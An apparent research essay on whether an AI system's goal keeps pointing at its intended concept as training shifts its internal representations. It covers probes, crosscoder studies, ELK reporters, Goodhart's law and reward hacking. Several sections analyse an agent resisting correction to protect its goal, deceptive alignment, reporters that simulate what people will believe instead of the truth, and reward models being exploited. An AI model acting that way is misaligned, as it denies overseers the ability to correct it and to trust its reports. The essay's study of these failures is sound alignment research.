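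This is good news for fixed read-outs, but a probe can still rank requests well after its threshold has stopped working well. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful before distillation, and the same probes flagged 38 to 68% of them afterward. A system whose goal was to refuse everything above that threshold could therefore refuse more harmless requests after distillation, even though its goal pointer hadn't changed.

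Results from other models are mixed. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that a sparse autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version. With Gemma v1 2B, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning of CLIP changes both the basis of its representation space and how strongly existing features fire. Penalizing the model for moving away from its original activations limited the change and kept CKA at 1.0. A CKA score can't rule out a rotation, but a penalty on the activations discourages one.

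Directions seem to move furthest during a model's original training. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed features through checkpoints (saved copies) of Pythia-410M. They trained a sparse autoencoder at each checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's autoencoder so that each feature kept the same index. Most features at first pointed in quite different directions from their final ones and settled only late in training. Many kept drifting after their meaning had become stable. In a sample of 256 features, some also changed meaning, from one word to another or from a single word to a broader concept.

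Xu and colleagues judged each feature's meaning by reading the texts that activated it most, which is a coarse test, and retraining the autoencoder may account for some of the drift. Still, a read-out fixed early in training would probably stop tracking its concept even if the concept's meaning stayed the same. A read-out fixed at the end of that training is much more likely to keep tracking its concept.

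### When training moves the read-out too

Joint training should cope with drift better. Each update is small, so the read-out has only a small error to correct before the next one. Xu and colleagues prove a simple result about the size of these updates. Let η be the learning rate, let G be the largest possible gradient, and suppose that activations change by at most L for each unit of change in the weights. Then one step of gradient descent changes an activation by at most

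‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖ ≤ ηLG

The bound applies to a single step. After 100,000 steps, the total change could be 100,000 times as large, so small updates give the read-out time to adapt but don't guarantee that it will.

The speed of correction matters too. Suppose the concept turns 5 degrees at each stage as before, and training then removes a fraction r of the angle θ between the concept and the read-out:

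θ_new = (1 − r)(θ_old + 5°)

If r is one half, the angle left after each correction never exceeds 5 degrees. If r is one fifth, it reaches about 18 degrees after ten stages and levels off at 20. If r is zero, the read-out is fixed and the angle reaches 50 degrees after ten stages.

Language models contain a read-out whose progress researchers can measure. At its last step, the model multiplies its final hidden state h by a row of weights w for each word, which gives that word's score. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, divide the change in a score between two checkpoints into three parts:

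Δ(h · w) = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

With a fixed read-out, Δw is zero and only the first part remains. Early in Pythia-6.9B's training, however, the read-out lagged behind the hidden states. By step 512, a probe on the hidden states could classify the subject of a sentence as singular or plural with nearly perfect accuracy, but the model's own read-out still performed at chance when selecting the verb form, such as "is" or "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

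He and colleagues then trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the read-out learned. The gap between a probe and the model's own predictions closed by step 1,024 at normal speed and at four times normal speed, and by step 2,048 at a quarter of normal speed. The researchers ran each setting only once, but the result fits the calculation above. The models' final prediction losses were almost the same.

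So a jointly trained read-out can catch up with a moving representation. But this case is favourable, because pretraining tests the word read-out at every word, while developers test a goal such as honesty far less often.

Training can also preserve a behaviour while the features behind it change. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied this in *Crosscoding Through Time* using crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders with one shared dictionary for several checkpoints. For checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens, they estimated how much removing each feature would reduce Pythia-1B's preference for the correct verb form. They then expressed each feature's three effects as shares of their total. The table shows some of the features.

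| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word part "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Compound nouns, mostly in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The model's accuracy passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed stable, but the model kept replacing some of the features that produced the correct verbs. A share of zero means that the feature had no effect on this task at that checkpoint, though the model may still have represented the concept. The optimist would see this replacement of features as joint adaptation, because the model kept the behaviour that training rewarded while some of its features changed. However, a read-out fixed on the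 compound-noun feature at 4 billion tokens would have stayed on that feature after it stopped influencing the choice of verb.

Concepts can also merge. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, Bayazit and colleagues found that features for one language gave way to features that covered several. If a goal concept widened in this way, the goal's target would change as much as it does in a split. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026), another crosscoder study, found that most features begin to form around the same point in pretraining, while more complex ones emerge later. If honesty is one of the complex ones, a goal that forms early has to start with a cruder concept.

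### What if training no longer tests the goal?

Joint training can correct a goal pointer only when an error in the pointer changes the training loss. Suppose the concept of truth has split into t (what is true) and g (what graders accept), and the system scores answers by αt + βg. If t and g are equal on every training example, the loss depends only on α + β. Gradient descent then shifts α and β by the same amount at every step, so α − β never changes.

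For example, if the split left α at 0.3 and β at 0.7, later training might raise both by 0.5, but the weight on acceptance would still be 0.4 higher than the weight on truth. More training of the same kind would never close this gap. Weight decay would slowly bring the two weights together, but an equal mix would still sometimes favour a persuasive falsehood over an unpopular truth.

Developers would need correctly labelled examples where t and g differ, such as medical claims that experts accepted until a clinical trial refuted them. Such examples are scarce, and graders tend to be least reliable on them. If the graders get them wrong, joint training moves the pointer towards acceptance even more efficiently.

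The tests may also stop. A developer might reward truthful answers for a while and then train the model only on mathematics. Rewards for mathematics would do little to correct a pointer that mostly affects medical answers, so during that training the pointer would behave more like a fixed read-out. The risk then depends on how much the new training changes unrelated concepts.

### Old concepts that stay in use

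The optimist expects such concepts to change little, because training should preserve a concept that still helps the network predict text or complete tasks. Studies of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, mostly support this. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning had hardly changed the models' activations. Their cosine similarity with the base model's was at least 0.9998, which is an angle of at most about one degree. After distillation, the similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96.

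*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual features in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as it learned to solve mathematical problems. Du and colleagues saved 13 checkpoints during training and trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from the base model and all the later checkpoints together, so each feature stood for the same direction throughout. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest in the late layers. Features for arithmetic signs, new steps and answer formatting became stronger, while some features for the content of the problems became weaker. Average activation could miss a feature that starts firing on different texts but just as strongly, but Du and colleagues report that turnover among the active features showed the same pattern.

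Reinforcement learning also seemed to draw mostly on abilities the model already had. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that a related model solved only after reinforcement learning, and the base model solved each within 64 attempts. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning a larger Qwen model on worked mathematical solutions mainly shifted a small subset of features. These models are small and the training was fairly short. Longer training may change more, since the share of correct answers, ignoring format, rose from 30% to 41% when Du and colleagues continued for 2,000 steps.

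But a model can keep its concepts and still change what it pursues. Du and colleagues took the features that reinforcement learning had strengthened and added their directions to the base model's activations. This raised the share of answers in the required format from 9% to 60%, compared with 53% after actual reinforcement learning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training steering vectors alone can match the mathematical performance of full reinforcement learning. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) trained only steering vectors for an image generator, SD3.5-M, and they improved it more than full training did.

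Adding the same vector s to every activation in a layer doesn't change the distances between the activations for different inputs. CKA also stays at exactly 1 at that layer, because it subtracts the mean before comparing two networks. A model's behaviour can therefore change a lot without changing either measure. If adding one vector can make a model format its answers differently, adding another might make it prefer acceptable answers to true ones while it represents both concepts as well as before.

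The parts of a network closest to a goal may also change more than the rest. Tsatsos cites a study by Nguyen and colleagues which found that the way a model computes a refusal depends on the post-training method, and that some methods produce a separate refusal mechanism. The general finding that training preserves most features may therefore overstate how stable a goal is.

### Would an agent protect its own goal?

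A capable agent might notice that its goal was about to drift and try to stop it. The argument is simple. Suppose an agent has the goal u and could either keep it or switch to another goal, v. Let π_u be the plan that achieves the most by u, and π_v the plan it would follow after switching. By definition,

u(π_u) ≥ u(π_v)

The agent makes the decision while it still has the goal u, so it has a reason to keep u. The argument has exceptions, such as when someone would reward the agent for switching. But it applies to a very wide range of goals, and it gets stronger as the agent gets better at predicting what it would do after a change.

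Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, treats the absence of this motive as something designers have to build in. He describes agents that are indifferent to value changes, at least those their programmers have told them to accept. Such an agent maximizes its old utility function before the change and its new one afterwards, and gains nothing by preventing or causing the change.

Goal preservation would help the optimist only if the agent had understood its goal correctly. The crystal-maker can make 100 crystals of type A or 300 of type B. If it reads its goal as "A only", keeping that reading will give it 100 valuable crystals, and switching to "A or B" will give it none, because it would then make type B. If it reads its goal as "A or B", keeping that reading will give it 300, and switching to "A only" will give it 100. Either way, the agent has a reason to protect its current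 reading, so an agent that had misread its designers would resist their correction for the same reason that one that had read them correctly would resist having its goal corrupted.

A network in training also doesn't choose its own weight updates. It could influence them only indirectly, for example by behaving in ways it expected to keep its goal unchanged. This would be deceptive alignment, and it would make the goal harder for developers to test.

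### Rescuing the utility function

When a goal's concept no longer fits the agent's ontology, protecting the goal isn't enough. De Blanc pointed out that the agent has to resolve this mismatch before it can plan at all. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, if something the agent values, X, turns out to consist of Y, the agent should value Y as it valued X.

The essay's example is a species that values warmth for its own sake. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, but nobody feels warm when they imagine moving particles. Some conclude that warmth was never real and nothing is left to value. Others conclude that warmth is real and made of moving particles, and they still prefer warm summers to cold winters. A good rescue resembles what someone would have believed if they had grown up with the new theory and never heard that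 it was a reason for despair.

This lets an optimist explain how a reasoning agent could succeed where a fixed read-out fails. The agent would find that its rough concept of truth had covered several things, consider why it had cared about truth, and move its goal to the right successor. People do this fairly well. *which values are stable under ontology* includes an argument that such changes hardly affect values. A person who loses their faith in God may have valued something that went with it, such as a sense of purpose, and can now pursue that directly. The argument seems right about many people, but it assumes there is already a fact about which of the accompanying things they valued. In the crystal example, past choices fitted every reading equally well.

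Arbital presents the rule as advice about how to reason, not as a prediction of what agents will do. It distinguishes three agents. The first is confused and knows it. The second has erased all its feelings about warmth and doesn't want them back. The third values the motion of particles as it used to value warmth. The second and third are equally consistent, so the confused agent can't choose between them just by wanting to be consistent. The case for becoming the third rests on intuitions the confused agent already has, and an AI might not share them.

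Even an agent that accepts the rule may have several ways to apply it. If the species had valued the heat of fireplaces and the heat of chilli peppers as one thing, it would have to decide whether both still counted. If it had come to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid was what mattered, it could look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity, or it could discard the theory and return to the original feeling of warmth. Arbital favours going back in this case, because the theory was based on a factual mistake, but leaves open how far to go back in general.

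People can go back because their basic feelings stay in place while their theories change. A commenter on the essay found it strange that this native representation never seems to change. A neural network may have nothing that stays fixed in this way, since further training can alter any of its weights. If the system in the truthfulness example had come to define truth as expert agreement, and then found that experts make mistakes, it might no longer have its original, cruder concept to go back to.

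A sensible reinterpretation can also change what an agent cares about. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) compares an egoist, who cares only about their own pleasure, with a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's. Both come to accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. The utilitarian's values hardly change, but the egoist no longer has a single future self to care about and may reasonably start to care about people who are partly them. This change involves no error in reasoning, yet it would surprise an outsider who had relied on the old goal.

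Arbital's last variation is close to the situation of an AI trained on human approval. Aliens whose basic sense of right and wrong is to obey a Hive Queen they believe knows everything begin to suspect that she doesn't. They could rescue their value by obeying queens who know a great deal, or by building a superintelligent queen, and these choices lead to very different futures. Arbital suggests that they would more likely ask the Hive Queen what to do.

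An AI could ask its developers in the same way, but it would have to ask while it still considered the question open. Once it settled on an interpretation, it would have a reason to protect it. According to Arbital, it may be lucky that people can't rewrite their own minds, since someone who adopts a bad ideal still has the old feelings and can change their mind again. An AI that could edit its own weights might remove its ability to change back.

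## What if the goal points to a near neighbour of the intended concept?

In the truthfulness example, the old goal fits "true" and "seems true to a human judge" equally well. Once the system can tell them apart, the goal may come to point to either one, even if the representation never drifts. The two concepts match on almost every statement that people can easily check, and differ mostly on those that are hard to check.

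### The direct translator and the human simulator

The best-known account of this ambiguity is in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu's (2021) report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. A sequence too complicated for people to follow might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good.

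To predict that video correctly, the AI presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal states. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses those states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers would train the reporter on simple scenes where people are sure of the answer, and hope it would also answer honestly about harder ones.

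"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two reporters that would pass this training. The direct translator finds the diamond in the AI's model of the vault and reports where it is. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and reports that.

| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in view | Yes | In the room | In the room |
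| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | Gone | Gone |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Gone | In the room |

The two reporters have the same training loss, so the training data doesn't favour the translator. Labelling mistakes would favour the simulator. If people mislabelled 10 of 1,000 scenes, a perfect translator's answers would differ from 10 of the labels, while a perfect simulator's would match them all.

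Better data helps only to a limited extent. Developers could have one person plan the tampering and label the result, since the planner knows about tricks that an observer would miss. But a simulator of a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would match those labels too. If AI assistants taught the labellers more science, the reporter could simulate the better-informed labellers, but it would still miss tampering that relied on physics nobody had taught them.

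Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they find one plausible case where it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that training could produce the simulator, but not how often it would.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth had described a broader version of the problem in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about things they can only infer, such as whether a stranger is happy or a smile is sincere. In his model, a person has a utility function u over latent variables X, and chooses actions to maximize its expected value, E[u(X)]. The person can act only on this estimate, but wants u(X) itself to be high. An AI that learns from the person's judgements may learn to raise the estimate rather than u(X).

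Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds with visible mass graves low, but overlooks killings the pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead would work only if they could predict the effects of those actions, had an accurate model of the world, and had concepts for what the AI was doing. A premodern thinker, for example, might have had no concept that covered genetic engineering. Watching what people choose is also limited, because their choices depend on their estimates, including mistaken ones, and can't show how much they value the happiness of people they will never affect.

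Wentworth's pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another system's model, correspond to the variables in a person's model. Some of the person's variables have no counterpart. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, but ghosts don't exist. "Tree", however, refers to a pattern that even an alien could recognise and use to make predictions.

His later work on natural latents gives conditions under which a counterpart must exist. But in the vault example, both "the diamond is in the room" and "people will think the diamond is in the room" have counterparts. So a guarantee that the intended concept survives doesn't stop the goal from moving to its neighbour.

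### Convergence can preserve both concepts

A system that guards diamonds needs to know where they are, and a system that deals with people needs to know what they will believe. Both concepts are useful for prediction, so both may be convergent, at least among systems that work with people or learn from them. Convergence would then make not only the intended concept but also its neighbour easier to find in a more capable system.

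*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some evidence that language models represent truth and past belief separately. It describes two probes, one trained to detect true statements and the other to detect what people believed in a particular era. The two probes pointed in nearly perpendicular directions.

This is good news for anyone who wants to read out one without the other. However, the truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether it is true. Past mistakes are also an easy case, because modern text often identifies them as mistakes. Much less text identifies the mistakes today's graders are making.

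### Is the intended concept simpler, or learned first?

The optimist can reply that what a network learns depends on more than the data. If the intended concept is simpler, faster to compute or learned earlier than its neighbour, training may favour it even when both concepts fit every example.

Christiano and colleagues take this reply seriously. A human simulator needs a whole model of how people think, while a translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the AI's terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model of people takes 1,000,000 bits to write down and that 10,000 concepts need definitions. At 20 bits per definition, the translator takes 200,000 bits and is much simpler than the simulator. But if the AI's ontology is so unfamiliar that each definition takes 200 bits, the translator takes 2,000,000 bits and the simulator is simpler.

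Convergence does support the optimistic view here, because shared concepts should have short definitions. But the argument that a truthful reporter is simpler than one that simulates people depends on the simulator having to build its model of people from scratch. A language model has already learned a great deal about what people believe and write. A reporter might be able to read "what people will think" from the model's existing states as easily as it reads "what is true", and then neither reporter would be simpler.

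Translation may also be faster, because it can reuse conclusions the AI has already reached. Christiano and colleagues find this argument more hopeful, but they describe a case in which the wrong answer is available first. A skilled robber rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and plans to steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The AI can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether the robber will steal it. A reporter that answers as soon as it knows either fact saves time, but it reports that the diamond is safe whether or not the theft will happen.

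ARC's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the AI's internal state, as a translator's should. A simulator could pass this test even though its answers didn't track the diamond, by using the internal state as a random seed to choose among the possible worlds that fit the video.

How strongly a network represents each concept may matter as well. In the earlier calculation, training that never separated truth (t) from acceptance (g) changed their weights by equal amounts. Suppose instead that the network represents them with different strengths, s_t and s_g, and scores answers by

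a·s_t·t + b·s_g·g

where a and b start at zero. Gradient descent then changes a in proportion to s_t and b in proportion to s_g. The total weights on truth and acceptance therefore have the ratio s_t² to s_g². If the network represents truth twice as strongly, truth gets 80% of the weight and acceptance gets 20%. If it represents acceptance twice as strongly, the shares are reversed.

Learning truth first could help even more. If the score already fits all the labels before the network represents acceptance separately from truth, training has no remaining error that would put weight on acceptance. This is probably the optimist's best case, but it fails if the labels contain mistakes that acceptance predicts and truth doesn't.

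Experiments offer some support for the optimist. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, then applied them to hard questions with "Bob". The probes recovered the correct answers to a significant extent, even though the models gave wrong ones. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated this kind of experiment on recurrent networks, which have a different architecture.

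So a model can keep a usable representation of truth even when it gives false answers. But the researchers had designed Bob's errors and knew the answers to the hard questions. The probes had to distinguish truth from an artificial mistake, which is easier than distinguishing truth from what a careful expert would accept.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using this hidden knowledge in training. The model learns from evaluators of varying quality and is told how good each one is, so that developers can later ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. An ideal evaluator would accept only the truth. But the model has to extrapolate from imperfect evaluators, and it might extrapolate to a very well-informed expert who can still be fooled.

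### How alien could an AI's ontology be?

The length of those definitions depends on how alien the AI's ontology is. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that this question accounts for most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky, who had written that an AI would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth then works out what would follow if natural abstractions failed completely.

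If the AI's ontology were alien to ours, human concepts would have no reliable translation into it. The AI couldn't adopt human values as its goal or follow instructions as people meant them. If it wanted to keep humans around, it would apply its own concept of "human", and might replace people with something that used fewer resources. Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, might be the one exception if it turned out to be an unusually natural concept. Wentworth puts about 10 to 20% on Yudkowsky being basically right about alien ontologies, and considers a 99% chance of doom reasonable if he is.

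Wentworth says this version is oversimplified. The more realistic worry is that a translation exists but is very long, so developers would have to instil it very precisely. This matches the example where each definition takes 200 bits and the simulator is simpler.

Yudkowsky's reply, described earlier, was narrower and focused on reflective concepts. He suggested that an AI that never experiences effort might have no concept of "easy to understand". It might instead track how well each of seven kinds of method works on a problem.

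One commenter asked whether two people should then misunderstand each other in the same way. Another answered that human brains share an architecture, which makes the problem a matter of degree. A third thought people could learn what an alien species valued without using any of the machinery they use to reflect on themselves, so an AI might learn about people the same way.

The third commenter seems right, especially about an AI that has read so much human writing. Such an AI is less likely to have a completely alien ontology. But a good model of people is also what the human simulator needs. And if Wentworth is right that most human concepts have short translations, "what people will accept" probably has one too.

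### The best of a million options

If the goal settles on a near neighbour, the harm depends on how well that neighbour tracks the intended concept among the options the system actually chooses.

Let V be how good an option really is, and U the score that the system gives it. Suppose both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.95. Then

V = 0.95U + 0.31ε

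where ε is independent noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. If the system picks the highest-scoring of a million options, we should expect a score of about 4.9. The noise averages zero, so the expected true value is 0.95 × 4.86, or about 4.6. A system that could see V directly would reach 4.9. The mismatch therefore costs about as much as searching 300,000 options instead of a million.

This result strongly supports the optimist. The gap between score and true value grows as the search gets larger, but the true value grows 19 times as fast. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the best of a million would have an expected true value of 2.4, and a larger search would still raise it.

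### When rare errors are very large

That result depends on large errors being extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as the true value plus an error:

U = V + X

They then consider only the options whose score exceeds some threshold t, and ask what happens to the average V of those options as t rises. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If X is independent of V and its tail falls off fast enough, as a bell curve's does, the average V rises without limit (as long as V itself has no upper bound). But if X has a much heavier tail than V, then

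E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V]

In that case, the strictest selection does no better than choosing at random, because options reach extreme scores through extreme errors, which are unrelated to their true value.

A high correlation doesn't rule this out. Suppose V is as before, but X follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which very large values are much more common than in a bell curve. If X is scaled to a standard deviation of about 0.33, the correlation between U and V is again 0.95. Among 100 options, the largest error is typically about 1 and the best true value is about 2.5, so the system still mostly picks good options. Among a million, the largest error is typically about 22 and the best true value is only 4.9, so the system almost always picks the option with the largest error.

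| Options searched | Expected true value with bell-curve error | Expected true value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 billion | 5.8 | 0.02 |
| 1 trillion | 6.8 | 0.002 |

Someone who tested the two scores on ordinary options would find the same correlation of 0.95 for both.

Developers often try to prevent such failures by penalizing a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The model then maximizes

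E[U] − β·KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its new and old behaviour, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores have a heavy tail, some policies reach any average score one likes while their KL stays as close to zero as one likes. An output with a score of t that appears with probability c/t adds about c to the average, and its cost in KL shrinks to zero as t grows. Whether training would find such a policy is less clear. They think it more likely that the score and the KL would both keep growing, in which case the true value might grow too.

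The researchers also checked two reward models, networks that learn to predict human ratings, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. This is reassuring about those two models, but the researchers couldn't search every possible text.

Light tails are also not enough if the errors depend on the true value. In one of their counterexamples, the true value V follows a bell curve, and only options with V between −1 and 1 have any error. That error is also bell-shaped, with a variance of 4, and averages zero at every V. The highest scores still go to these mediocre options, because only they can have a large error, so stricter selection can't push the average true value above 1.

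Graders' errors about truthfulness probably depend on whether a statement is true, because a writer who doesn't have to stick to the facts has more ways to please a grader.

### Image classifiers under attack

Close agreement does break down under a directed search in real image classifiers. Attackers can search for the barely noticeable image changes, mentioned earlier, that alter a classifier's answer. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes a similar failure without an attacker. If someone searches for the image that a classifier rates as most like an apple, the result departs from what people would call an apple.

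The essay's hopeful evidence comes from Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). They argue that training on labelled photographs produces a classifier that agrees with human vision in most cases but not all, and that attackers look for the exceptions. Their classifier processes each image at four resolutions at once, from 32 pixels across down to 4, with added noise and small shifts. This imitates how people see an object from different distances and as their eyes move.

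The classifier also combines predictions from several layers, because an attack that makes the final layer predict a car may leave earlier layers still predicting a dog. A voting rule called CrossMax keeps any one layer from dominating. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the design on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small images in 10 and 100 categories, and let attackers change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under a standard set of attacks, without the usual training on attacked images. They also proposed that a model is likely to be robust if people can usually make sense of the attacks on it.

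Later tests found much less robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that the random noise and CrossMax mostly made successful attacks harder to find. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, found attacks on that easier version, and applied them to the real classifier. They used models trained with the publicly released code, so their starting figure for CIFAR-10 is lower than the original claim.

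| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 64% |
| Standard set | 62% | 48% |
| Attacks adapted to this defence | 11% | 14% |

These figures come from a corrected version of their paper. The original reported accuracy near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that a bug had let the attack's changes build up over 20 rounds to as much as 160, over a limit of 8. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the classifier.

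Fort also questions whether every successful attack is a failure of the classifier. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of possible labels. Like the classifier, most people took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If an attack also changes what people see, the classifier is arguably right to change its answer.

That is a fair point, but two images and a short list of labels are weak evidence about attacks in general. Zhang and colleagues found that people could make sense of some of the successful changes but not others. A concept that looks human when people inspect it can still fail when someone searches for its errors. The defence may still bring machine concepts somewhat closer to human ones, but the remaining gap is much larger than the essay suggests.

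These attacks are harsher than most searches an AI would carry out, because the attacker can adjust every pixel and knows exactly how the classifier works. An AI that chooses among real actions has less control over the inputs to its goal concept.

### Learned rewards under strong optimisation

Reward models are closer to an AI's goals than image classifiers are, because developers train other models to maximise a reward model's scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports Gao and colleagues' finding that the gap between learned and true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation more narrowly, as the stage at which raising the learned reward strictly lowers the true reward.

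An imperfect reward doesn't always lead to that stage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the best from a larger set of answers does no harm. Errors matter when they favour the behaviour that optimisation finds. The paper reports a case from work by Wahi in which changing a prompt raised the agreement between a model's explanations and the reference explanations from 23% to 80%. The model had copied the wording of the references and was no more precise at finding defects.

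*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a failure like the one in the truthfulness example. Researchers trained a legal reasoning model by reinforcement learning on a proxy reward and separately measured its true accuracy on 84 test examples. The last column gives a score, up to 1, for how lawyerly its answers looked.

| Training step | Proxy reward | Accuracy | Lawyerly appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
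| 15 | −0.350 | 50% | 0.890 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% | 0.916 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% | 0.937 |

On 320 examples, the model's accuracy was 43 percentage points lower after training than before. It got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and only four changed in the other direction. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. But the correlation between the proxy and the true reward stayed near zero during training, so the study is a better example of a bad reward than of a near neighbour of the true one.

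A single flaw in a reward model can also make training fail. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The model being trained with it learned to keep apologising, until training collapsed. The paper proposes continually updating the reward model with information from the trained model's internal states, so that a flaw doesn't stay fixed long enough to be exploited.

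Optimisation can also make a system succeed more often while making a particular kind of failure more common. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots learned from a reward model that judged their success visually. The reward model distinguished success from failure well overall, but it sometimes gave credit when the robot had handled the wrong object. Optimising against it could increase both real successes and wrong-object failures, so developers who looked only at the success rate would have seen an improvement.

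The optimist can fairly object that these reward models were cruder than the concepts a much more capable system would have, and that a better concept of truth would leave fewer and smaller errors to exploit. But a more capable system would also search more options. In the heavy-tailed example, the largest error grows with the cube root of the number of options, so searching a thousand times as many would cancel out a tenfold reduction in every error.
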